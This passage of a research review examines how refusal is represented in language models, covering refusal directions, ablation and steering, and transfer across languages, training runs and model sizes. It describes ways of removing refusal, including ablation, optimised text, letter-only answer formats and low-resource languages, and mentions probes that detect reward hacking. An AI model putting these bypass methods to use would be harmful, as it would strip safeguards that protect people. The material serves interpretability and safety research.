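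The most likely candidate is the direction from WildGuardMix requests chosen by refusal label, which flipped 95.7 per cent of them. It is still an imperfect match, because it flipped only 25 per cent of the non-safety refusals in the larger comparison. The claim isn't true of safety directions in general, though it is probably true of one well-chosen direction.

### Why angles do not settle the question

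The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they have different effects. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing one still leaves √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 of the other's length. If that remainder affects refusal, the two directions can affect it differently.

A right angle between two directions can also be misleading, because removing one direction can still weaken the other in a later layer. Suppose an activation has a strength of 4 along direction v and 1 along direction r, which is at right angles to v. Removing v leaves the strength along r at 1. But if the next layer adds half of the strength along v to r, the strength along r rises to 3 in the unedited model and stays at 1 in the edited model.

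Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for refusal directions by starting from a random direction, rather than a difference in means, and adjusting it to meet essentially the same three criteria that Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidates. With this method, they found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

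They extended the search to whole sets of directions. A concept cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

The vectors b are at right angles to each other, and the search favours sets in which every combination controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, as they added dimensions, the least effective directions in a cone became worse at controlling refusal.

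A cone does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on a single feature u, and four perpendicular directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Adding any of them pushes the model half as far along u as adding u itself, which may be enough to cause refusal. But ablating one of them removes only 25 per cent (0.5²) of the feature. A single feature could therefore explain the steering results fairly easily, but it is harder to explain with one feature why ablation works throughout a cone.

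Wollschläger and colleagues use a stricter test. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer considered. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, each direction added to the ablation reduced refusal further, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the usual direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't produce this improvement.

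This is good evidence that the usual direction isn't the only way to control refusal. It is less certain that the model relies on the others in ordinary use. The researchers found them by optimising for an effect, which risks exploiting dormant pathways, and checked independence only at the last token of harmful prompts. They also showed that optimised text could weaken one of these directions, and that 36 per cent of the prompts with such text got past the model's refusals. So prompts can affect the direction, but it may still play little part in refusing ordinary requests.

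### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Several directions could also reflect successive steps in one process, in which the model first recognises a particular kind of harm and then produces a more general signal to refuse. Yeo and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused. For each category, they selected the 20 latents with the largest estimated effect on refusal. Seven of Gemma's latents appeared in every category's set, as did ten of Llama's.

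Suppressing these shared latents stopped more refusals than suppressing the category-specific latents did, even for requests in the matching category. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific latents had little effect. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent refusal and the category-specific ones represent kinds of harm.

To test whether the specific latents drive the shared ones, they multiplied the specific latents' values by −3 and measured the shared latents at the end of the prompt. The shared latents' activity fell by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Doing the same to random sets containing 100 times as many latents reduced the shared latents' activity by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama.

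So the category-specific latents can influence the shared ones, at least when a researcher sets them to negative values, which they never take naturally. The evidence for the labels "harm" and "refusal" is weaker. A latent for harmfulness in general would appear in every category, so this method would count it as a refusal latent. Such latents may well exist, since the Claude 3.5 Haiku study proposes general "harmful request" features.

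A more direct approach compares requests that are equally harmful but get different replies. Joad and colleagues did this to check their directions. They contrasted harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests it answered, and found a direction with a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7 to the ordinary refusal direction. The same contrast for harmless requests gave a similarity of only about 0.1 in their largest dataset. Their "over-refusal" category can't be used for this comparison because its refusal side consists of XSTest's unsafe requests.

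Both similarities should be high if the ordinary direction represented only the decision to refuse, and near zero if it represented only harmfulness. The results suggest that it represents both, though harmless requests that a model refuses are unusual, and the direction computed from them was less stable than the others.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions, also built a monitor called Latent Guard from the model's activations at the request's tokens. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) object that a difference in mean activations at those tokens may only reflect the words in the request. The 2026 paper also finds that, at the same rate of false alarms, harm monitors detect harmful requests no better than models' own refusals do. This doesn't rule out a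 separate representation of harm, but it makes the separation less useful in practice than one might hope.

Zhang and Sun (2026) likewise split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. Joad and colleagues report that interventions on these directions were highly effective at bypassing refusals. This is compatible with refusal being a single two-stage process.

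### Disguised requests and multiple-choice questions

Yeo and colleagues tested the effect of wording in unedited models. They took harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm explicit again, and kept those that the tested model refused in explicit form. In Gemma, the shared latents were 73 per cent weaker on disguised requests that the model answered than on the explicit versions, but only 18 per cent weaker on disguised requests that it refused. In Llama, the figures were 40 and 10 per cent.

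The same few latents therefore track refusal across different wordings, which is evidence for a common refusal feature. When the disguise succeeded, the latents that the researchers associate with specific harms also weakened, by 49 per cent in Gemma and 10 per cent in Llama. Perhaps Gemma often fails to detect a disguised harm, while Llama detects it but doesn't refuse.

Whether a model refuses can depend on the answer format, even when the subject stays the same. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options to make the questions open-ended and sampled several replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10 per cent of its replies to the open-ended questions and Qwen3-8B in about 1 per cent. In the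 multiple-choice format, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

Most of the change came from the instruction to reply with only a letter. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability that its reply began with "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not this instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. The wording of the instruction made little difference, and it didn't matter whether the instruction came from the user or the system prompt.

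This measure partly guarantees the result, because a model that obeys the instruction can't begin with "I". The activations are more informative. At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 when they were open-ended, but only about 0.035 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The refusal signal for multiple-choice questions was therefore already weak before layers 15 to 18, where the model settled on a letter.

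Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that choosing an answer competes with refusing. But the heads they disabled are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the weak signal at layer 11. The instruction seems to have at least two effects, an early one that keeps the refusal signal low and a late one that favours the letters. Both are much less clear in Qwen, where disabling the heads didn't bring refusal back.

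These results fit the idea that refusal requires the direction. They don't show that multiple-choice questions use a different refusal mechanism, because the models hardly refused them. A single direction also doesn't explain why an instruction about format would prevent the model from activating it.

### Other languages

Translation changes nearly all the words in a request but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of whether the refusal direction depends on particular words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

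Ablating the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai were about as effective. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating any of them raised compliance to around 90 per cent or more across the safety-aligned languages. The directions were also roughly parallel.

Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages, because unedited models complied with most harmful requests in it. Gemma-2-9B complied with 57 per cent of them, against 0.4 per cent in English. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba to 87 per cent, so refusals in Yoruba also depended largely on that direction.

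In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. The unedited model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests in English, 25 per cent in Belarusian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100 per cent in all four languages, and removing the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only to 6 per cent, and removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33 per cent.

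Because compliance starts so high in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova also reports how much of the possible increase each edit achieves:

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

By this measure, the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no effect or the opposite effect in Bashkir and Tajik, except for one increase of 0.06. Ivanova concludes that these directions don't reliably change refusal in any language. This conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, which raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 per cent, or 63 per cent of the possible increase.

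We should expect these directions to be weak. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless Bashkir requests won't contain much of a refusal signal. Activations for the two kinds of request were also much less separated in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. The failure to find a good direction in these languages is therefore little evidence about whether they have their own refusal mechanism. The English direction's control over the few refusals that remain is better evidence on that question.

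Adding the English direction had a more limited effect. It reduced compliance from 25 to 1 per cent in Belarusian, but compliance was still 41 per cent in Bashkir, down from 88, and 43 per cent in Tajik, down from 92. An amount that causes refusal in one language may be too little in another, perhaps because the model starts further from refusing.

### One feature or several mechanisms

These findings could mean that a model has a single refusal feature, and that the various directions are versions of it mixed with information about topic, style or language. They could also mean that several mechanisms can each lead the model to refuse, and that these look alike because they all produce similarly worded refusals.

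For harmful requests, most of the evidence points to a shared feature late in the process. Intervening on one direction can stop nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals, a direction found in one language works in many others, and the same few latents weaken when a disguised request gets past refusal. The earlier steps seem more varied, since models use different latents for different harms and may fail to recognise a harm in one language that they recognise in another. A description of the shared feature would then let us predict what the model does once the feature is active, but not which requests activate it.

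The evidence for a single feature is weaker for other kinds of refusal. The best direction that Joad and colleagues tested in Gemma flipped 97 per cent of safety refusals but only 41 per cent of refusals of requests that the model couldn't properly fulfil. This suggests that refusals of the second kind depend partly on something else, which makes sense because a model can decline to describe a missing photograph without judging the request harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues also found independent directions for refusing harmful requests, which is a reason to doubt that one direction accounts for all such refusals.

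Exchanging the direction's natural values between categories would be a stronger test than any of these. A researcher could measure the direction's strength in a refused request about fraud, then set it to that strength in a harmless request that closely matches a refused one about weapons. If both categories share one feature, this should cause about as much refusal as using the strength from the weapons request. The researcher could then run the removal test on refused requests in each category. If refusals persisted in one category but not in another, the category where they persisted would have a route to refusal that the direction doesn't cover.

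## Whether one description covers different models, training methods and sizes

A feature that covers many kinds of request in one model may still be specific to that model. When researchers report the same refusal feature in several models, they can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Same recipe | One procedure finds a direction that controls refusal in each model |
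| Same role | The direction responds to the same requests in each model and contributes as much to refusal |
| Same after mapping | A linear map between the models turns one model's direction into a direction that works in the other |
| Same vector | The unchanged list of numbers works in both models |

The recipe for finding a refusal direction has the most support across models. Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in all 13 of their chat models, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Using directions from two different recipes, Wollschläger and colleagues induced refusal in every model they tested. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering also controls refusal in models such as LLaDA-8B, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

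The same method can work in two models even if the direction it finds has a different role in each. In Che and Li's tests, for example, removing the direction for unfamiliar names had a much larger effect in Gemma than in Llama.

Requiring refusal features to match as identical vectors is too strict for models that started from different random weights. Suppose one model uses the direction (1, 0) for refusal, and another is an exact copy except that its activation space has been rotated by 90 degrees, so it uses (0, 1). The two models give identical replies to every prompt, but ablating (1, 0) stops refusal in the original and leaves the copy's refusal signal intact. Showing that the features match would require a map that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1).

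### Separate training runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on real models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took three base models of one billion parameters that differed only in the random seed of pretraining, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They made four versions of each by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Ablating each of the 12 models' own refusal direction raised the average share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse from 26 to 94 per cent.

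The researchers then ablated directions borrowed from other models and compared the effects:

relative rise = (rate with borrowed direction − rate before) / (rate with own direction − rate before)

| Source of the borrowed direction | Average relative rise |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different safety-training run | 1.007 |
| Different base model, unchanged | 0.003 |
| Different base model, rotated | 0.903 |
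| Different base model, rotated with a mismatched map | 0.043 |

The researchers found the rotation by aligning the two models' activations on the same tokens from 512 instructions not used to compute the directions. A rotation can't create a refusal direction that wasn't there, so the success must come from the borrowed direction. Separately pretrained models therefore seem to have matching directions in different coordinates, while two versions of one base model also share the coordinates.

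However, the map may not translate between the models in general. About half of the activations used to fit it came from chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. When the researchers left those out, the map no longer aligned the directions well for the models built on one of the three bases (cosine similarity fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.12 and 0.30). For those models, the match may hold mainly at the template tokens.

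In five of the 12 models, no candidate direction passed Arditi's selection rules until the researchers dropped the requirement that ablation leave predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. The best layer and token position also varied between models.

The models also differed in which requests they refused. In a larger comparison covering 25 sets of pretraining data, refusal rates on individual disguised requests had a correlation of 0.98 between models with the same base and 0.81 between models that shared only their pretraining data. Two models can therefore have matching directions for controlling refusal and still refuse different requests.

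### Base models and their chat versions

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so a direction might work in both without any mapping between them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, challenged the assumption that refusal comes only from finetuning. The three base models they tested refused an average of 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90 per cent for the chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat version's refusal direction could both induce and prevent refusal in the base model. The researchers concluded that finetuning had strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

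LLaMA 1 7B was the exception. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing, and the base model's direction did not stop the chat version from refusing. Steering with the base model's direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help.

LLaMA 1 was also the only one of the three whose pretraining data predated ChatGPT. Commenters questioned whether the other two were really base models, since Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 1.5's may have too. Chatbot text is one possible source of refusals, but a base model may also refuse simply because it predicts that an assistant would. A follow-up in the comments found that Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests after a bare prompt and all of them, often incompetently,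 when the prompt described a helpful and polite AI assistant.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer in the other direction, from base to chat. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's chat version (Instruct) and with a version that had only supervised finetuning on the public Tulu 3 dataset. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused after ablation, then the percentage of harmless requests refused after addition.

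| Direction used | Base model | Tulu version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 0 |
| Base model's | 17 / 59 | 99 / 85 | 95 / 8 |
| Tulu version's | not reported | 79 / 100 | 36 / 98 |
| Instruct version's | not reported | not reported | 1 / 100 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction generally doesn't transfer. The ablation results support this, but adding the base model's direction made the Tulu version refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. The Tulu direction worked better in Meta's model than in the Tulu version. Ablating it in Meta's model had 64 per cent of the effect of ablating Meta's own direction (62 points against 97), even though the two versions had different post-training.

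The base model's direction also had little effect in the base model, lowering refusal only from 21 to 17 per cent. So its failure in the chat model doesn't prove that the two models refuse in different ways. For example, suppose both use the direction (1, 0) for refusal. Because the base model seldom refuses, its contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects differences in topic and is (1, 5), or about (0.2, 0.98) when scaled to length one. Ablating this direction in the chat model removes only 0.2², or 4 per cent, of the refusal signal, while ablating (1, 0) in the base model removes all of it. Transfer would then work only from chat to base, as Du and colleagues describe. This doesn't explain why adding the base model's direction affected the two chat versions so differently.

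Post-training moves some features less than this. In the same study, the base model's truthfulness direction changed the chat versions' true-or-false answers about as strongly as their own directions did.

### The training objective

The Tulu and Instruct versions differ in both their data and their training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried to isolate the method. They finetuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

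- Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe, which the model learns to produce before its reply.
- ORPO trains the model to favour a preferred reply over a rejected one.

Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from the same collection of safety data.

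Refusal directions were computed from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, each training method moved the direction away from the base model's, and the methods' directions also differed from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

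The mismatch in data can't easily explain this pattern, because the two methods that used the same prompts were not the most similar pair. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of it either, since directions computed from different samples of prompts usually had similarities above 0.9. Random variation in training may also matter little, because directions transferred almost perfectly between Chang and colleagues' safety-training runs.

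The reasoning itself is a more serious complication. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Gemma and Qwen write a block of reasoning whether or not the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, these versions are about to start reasoning, while the SFT and ORPO versions are about to answer or refuse. A direction read there could differ because refusal comes later, even if the mechanism is similar. But the delay is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama's reasoning version often refused plainly harmful requests without reasoning first, and its direction still differed from the others.

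The angles don't show whether the differences affect behaviour. Swapping directions between the versions, as Du and colleagues did, would test that. Nguyen and colleagues instead steered each version with its own direction, and the side effects depended heavily on the model. In Llama, at a steering strength of 10, accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 28–36 per cent to 0–4 per cent. In Gemma, it stayed roughly level even at a strength of 20. They take this to mean that refusal overlaps with general ability in Llama but not in Gemma. However, they used the same range of strengths for all the models, and the same strength can be a larger push relative to one model's activations than to another's.

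### Dictionaries shared by several models

Directions are easy to compute afresh for each model, but the latents of an SAE need new training and new labels. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose training one dictionary on several models and reusing it. Their encoder E reads four models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of 65,536 feature values, most of them zero:

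z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

Each model has its own decoder, which turns this list back into that model's activation. To add a fifth model, the researchers keep the dictionary and its labels and fit only a new linear decoder, which approximates the new model's activation from the list. They then train a separate SAE on the part of the activation that the decoder fails to reconstruct.

Wu and Che did this once with Mistral-7B as the new model and once with Qwen2.5-7B. The other models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. The new decoders left 59 per cent of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73 per cent in Qwen's, compared with 31 to 53 per cent for models used to train the dictionary. The shared features therefore miss much of what the new models represent, or at least a linear decoder cannot recover it from them.

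To find refusal features, the researchers compared feature values on 100 harmful requests when a refusal followed and when a compliant opening followed. They then added the new model's decoder directions for the top ten features at the prompt's tokens. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 28 to 58 per cent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

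This is good evidence that a linear map can carry features involved in refusal to a model that had no part in the dictionary's training. It is weaker evidence that the features have the same role there. The feature values come from the four original models, so a feature can be active on a prompt even if the new model represents nothing like it. The researchers also selected and tested the features on the same set of harmful requests, and they tested only increases in refusal. Adding Arditi's direction makes models refuse harmless requests, but adding these features didn't. Perhaps the features strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, or perhaps the intervention was too small to create one.

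The dictionary also contains features for particular harms. Wu and Che measure how strongly each model uses a feature by the length of the feature's decoder vector for that model, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is the model's median. One feature, which a language model labelled as deceptive or harmful requests such as phishing and secret tracking, scored 0.74 in OLMo, 0.59 in Llama, 0.49 in Mistral, 0.46 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. The low score doesn't show that Qwen is less sensitive to such requests, because two unrelated features from the same dictionary, one of them for robots and machines, scored about as low in Qwen.

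Some of Qwen's refusals depended on activity outside the shared features. Qwen refused to engage every time on a set of political prompts. Suppressing six features from the separate SAE while the model wrote its reply lowered the refusal rate to 64 per cent and left replies on unrelated subjects essentially unchanged. A description of refusal based on the shared features would have missed the role of these six. But since the decoder missed so much of Qwen's activity, the six features may not be unique to Qwen. Wu and Che present the finding as relative to the models they chose for comparison.

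*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) maps steering vectors directly from one model to another, using a linear map fitted between the vectors that the two models use to score possible next tokens. Steering vectors transferred from the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model mostly had effects similar to those of the original vectors.

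Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps between the activations of seven models, covering 42 pairings. The models came from three families and had one to eight billion parameters. The maps transferred a steering intervention and a detector for false answers better than earlier methods did. They worked best when each layer of one model could draw on several layers of the other, so looking for a refusal feature at the same relative depth in two models may be too simple. However, the maps include a non-linear step, so their success doesn't show that the models' features match linearly. A flexible enough map could also compute part of the result itself, a problem that Sutter and colleagues identified for causal abstraction.

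### Size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions in which one option was a refusal and the other began to comply. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in the probability of the correct answer. The effect shrank with size, and they summarised it with a curve:

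y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here *x* is the number of parameters in billions and *y* is the largest effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so almost all of the decline is between the two smaller models. With three adjustable numbers and only three models to describe, the curve would fit almost any decline that levels off. It is therefore little evidence about larger models.

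Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in larger models drowns out the vector. But a weaker response to steering at one layer doesn't mean the feature matters less. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation reduced refusal in all three of these models. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect test, because the answer format can suppress the refusal signal, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B.

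Smaller models may be easier to disrupt with any edit. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) compared refusal directions with random ones in Qwen models. Ablating random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22 to 45 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B. Removing even ten random directions did not change refusal rates in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Some of the apparent effect of ablating a refusal direction in a very small model could therefore come from general damage to the model.

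The same paper reports that removing one direction, found with its own method, raised the share of harmful answers from 20 to 73 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B and from 1 to 77 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five raised it to 94 and 96 per cent respectively. More than one direction seems to matter in both models, but two models from different generations can't show a trend with size.

None of these studies shows how the number of refusal directions, or the overlap between categories of refusal, changes as models grow to 70 billion parameters and beyond. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares its 11 categories only in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and cites the lack of public SAEs for larger ones. That justifies not studying latents in larger models, but computing differences in means doesn't require an SAE. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only one size per model family.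 They note that research on whether circuits stay the same as models grow has mixed results and covers only models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters.

Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each MLP is split into many smaller networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Nguyen and colleagues left such models out because an effect that they traced to a layer's MLP might come from just one of its experts. This is mainly a problem for circuits. These models still have a residual stream, so researchers can compute and ablate a direction in the usual way. But the ablation might change which experts later layers use, and its effect would then combine the loss of the refusal signal with the change in experts.

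### Models that reason before they answer

If a model answers immediately, the end of the prompt is a sensible place to look for its decision to refuse, but a model that reasons first could make that decision later. For example, OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason about its safety policy before answering, and that reasoning could change how they respond.

Ablating the refusal direction has been less effective in some reasoning models. In the Ouro family, it reduced refusal far less in the reasoning version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model than in the ordinary one. It also had little success in GPT-OSS-20B, but that model combines reasoning with a mixture-of-experts architecture, so either could be responsible. In both cases, the direction might matter less, or the researchers might have computed it in the wrong place.

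Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiments had mixed results. The table shows how often four model versions gave harmful answers to disguised requests, before and after the researchers steered them towards refusal at the highest strength.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning-augmented SFT | 32.4% | 30.8% |

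Steering worked better in the reasoning version of Gemma and hardly at all in the reasoning version of Qwen. The researchers suggest that reasoning may amplify the vector's effect in Gemma. They steered Qwen's reasoning version at later layers than its SFT version, which could account for some of the difference. Steering had a large effect in Qwen's SFT version, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell from 59 to 30 per cent, so some of that effect may come from damage to the model.

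In their sample replies, the model's answer matches its reasoning. The Gemma version reasoned that one request was harmful and refused it, while the Llama version reasoned that a disguised request for misinformation was safe and complied. The reasoning may have determined the replies, but the replies may also have been determined beforehand and the reasoning generated to match. In Gemma's reasoning version, the refusal direction was also unusually strong in two late layers. The researchers say that testing whether this causes refusal would require interventions at individual reasoning tokens, which they leave for future work.

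Wu and Che's results on political prompts are a reason to test the reply as well as the prompt. Suppressing the six features reduced Qwen2.5's refusals only when the researchers did it while the model was writing its reply. Suppressing them on the prompt's tokens alone had no effect, even at a much higher strength. Qwen2.5 isn't a reasoning model, so even in models that answer directly, an intervention on the prompt may miss part of what produces refusal.

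A removal test could distinguish between the possibilities. A researcher would take a harmful request that the model refuses and set the direction at the end of the prompt to its value on a matched harmless request. The researcher would make this edit in two runs, letting the model write new reasoning in one and keeping the unedited model's reasoning in the other.

| Refusal with new reasoning | Refusal with original reasoning | Likely explanation |
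|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The feature affects the reply even when the reasoning stays the same |
| Falls | Unchanged | The feature affects the reply through the reasoning |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model can refuse without the feature at that point |

If the effect acts through the reasoning, a monitor that measures the feature at the end of the prompt could still catch many harmful requests. It would miss requests that the model identifies as harmful only during its reasoning.

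## What circuits explain that features do not

Removing a feature can show that a refusal depends on it, but not what in the request activated the feature or how the feature changed the reply. A circuit should show both. Whether that detail is needed depends on what the explanation is for.

### How much to explain

Researchers often choose refusal features by how strongly they activate on harmful prompts. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong activation doesn't show causal influence, because the later steps that determine refusal may not use the feature at all. The feature may be responding only to the topic or phrasing of the request.

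If a later component reads the residual stream along a direction *w*, a latent with activation value *f* and write direction *d* contributes *f* × (*d* · *w*) to what that component reads. Ranking latents by activation can therefore put one that contributes nothing above one that contributes something. For example, a latent with a value of 10 contributes nothing if its direction is at right angles to *w*, while a latent with a value of 2 contributes 1 if *d* · *w* is 0.5.

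Descriptions of features can also mislead. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, all three candidates looked as if they might represent blue, but one was active on text not specifically related to blue. A label such as "harmful request" is therefore weak evidence that a feature causes a particular refusal.

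The usual reply is that monitoring and control don't require a circuit. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) that detect when a model is gaming its reward. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes a production system that screens all its traffic with a probe. But it also describes standard probes that were trained on short inputs and missed 99 per cent of attacks in long ones.

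Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This work includes monitoring activations directly.

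Another part is finding out why a model misbehaved, including which aspects of the situation drove its decision. An alarm doesn't show this, and its accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show whether it will fail on long ones. A partial circuit might help with both problems, so the team's change of priorities is a better argument against requiring a complete circuit than against tracing circuits at all.

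### Tracing the refusal direction backwards

A modest step from a feature towards a circuit is to start with the refusal direction and look for earlier features that affect it. Researchers tried this in Gemma 2 2B-IT. They measured the direction's strength, *R*, at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt, then computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. The gradient, ∇*R*, gives the change in the earlier activations that would raise *R* fastest. For an SAE latent with write direction *d*ᵢ,

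sensitivity of R to latent i = dᵢ · ∇R

This estimates how much *R* would rise if one added a little of the latent. To estimate how much the latent is already contributing, one also has to multiply by its activation value:

estimated contribution of latent i = fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇R)

An inactive latent contributes nothing, even if its sensitivity is high. The researchers ranked latents by sensitivity, so they were looking for concepts that could push the model into refusing, whether or not the model was already representing them.

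Gemma answered three harmless prompts written to be close to the boundary of refusal. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, and its top latents included sexual content and domination. Another asked about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and its top latents included infectious disease. The third asked about getting a client to pay for a service, and its top latents included scams and fakes.

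Adding one of these latents to the prompt's tokens made Gemma refuse, usually when added at about the latent's maximum activation on ordinary text. The reasons it gave matched the latent. With the infectious-disease latent, for example, it cited concerns about creating a dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect on *R*. For the hugging prompt, the latents with the most negative sensitivities were about friendly contact, such as greetings and farewells.

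This gives a plausible account of how different concerns could activate one refusal direction. However, the prompts were hand-picked, and the researchers said the method was sensitive to phrasing and didn't give interpretable results for prompts far from the boundary. They also tested only whether adding a concept causes refusal. To show that Gemma refuses real requests for these reasons, one would have to remove the concepts it represents in requests it refuses.

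### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a refusal back to the prompt. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product on its own but refuses to advertise the combination, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas. The refusal depends on an inference about the two products together, so a feature that responds to alarming words would not explain it.

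The researchers built the attribution graph in the same way as the one about Dallas, with transcoder features, error nodes for what these miss, and the original attention patterns. With those patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

They then worked backwards from the "I" that begins the refusal, discarded the nodes and links that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand. The main path through the resulting graph was:

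words for the two products → dangers of mixing them → harmful request → the assistant should refuse → begin with "I"

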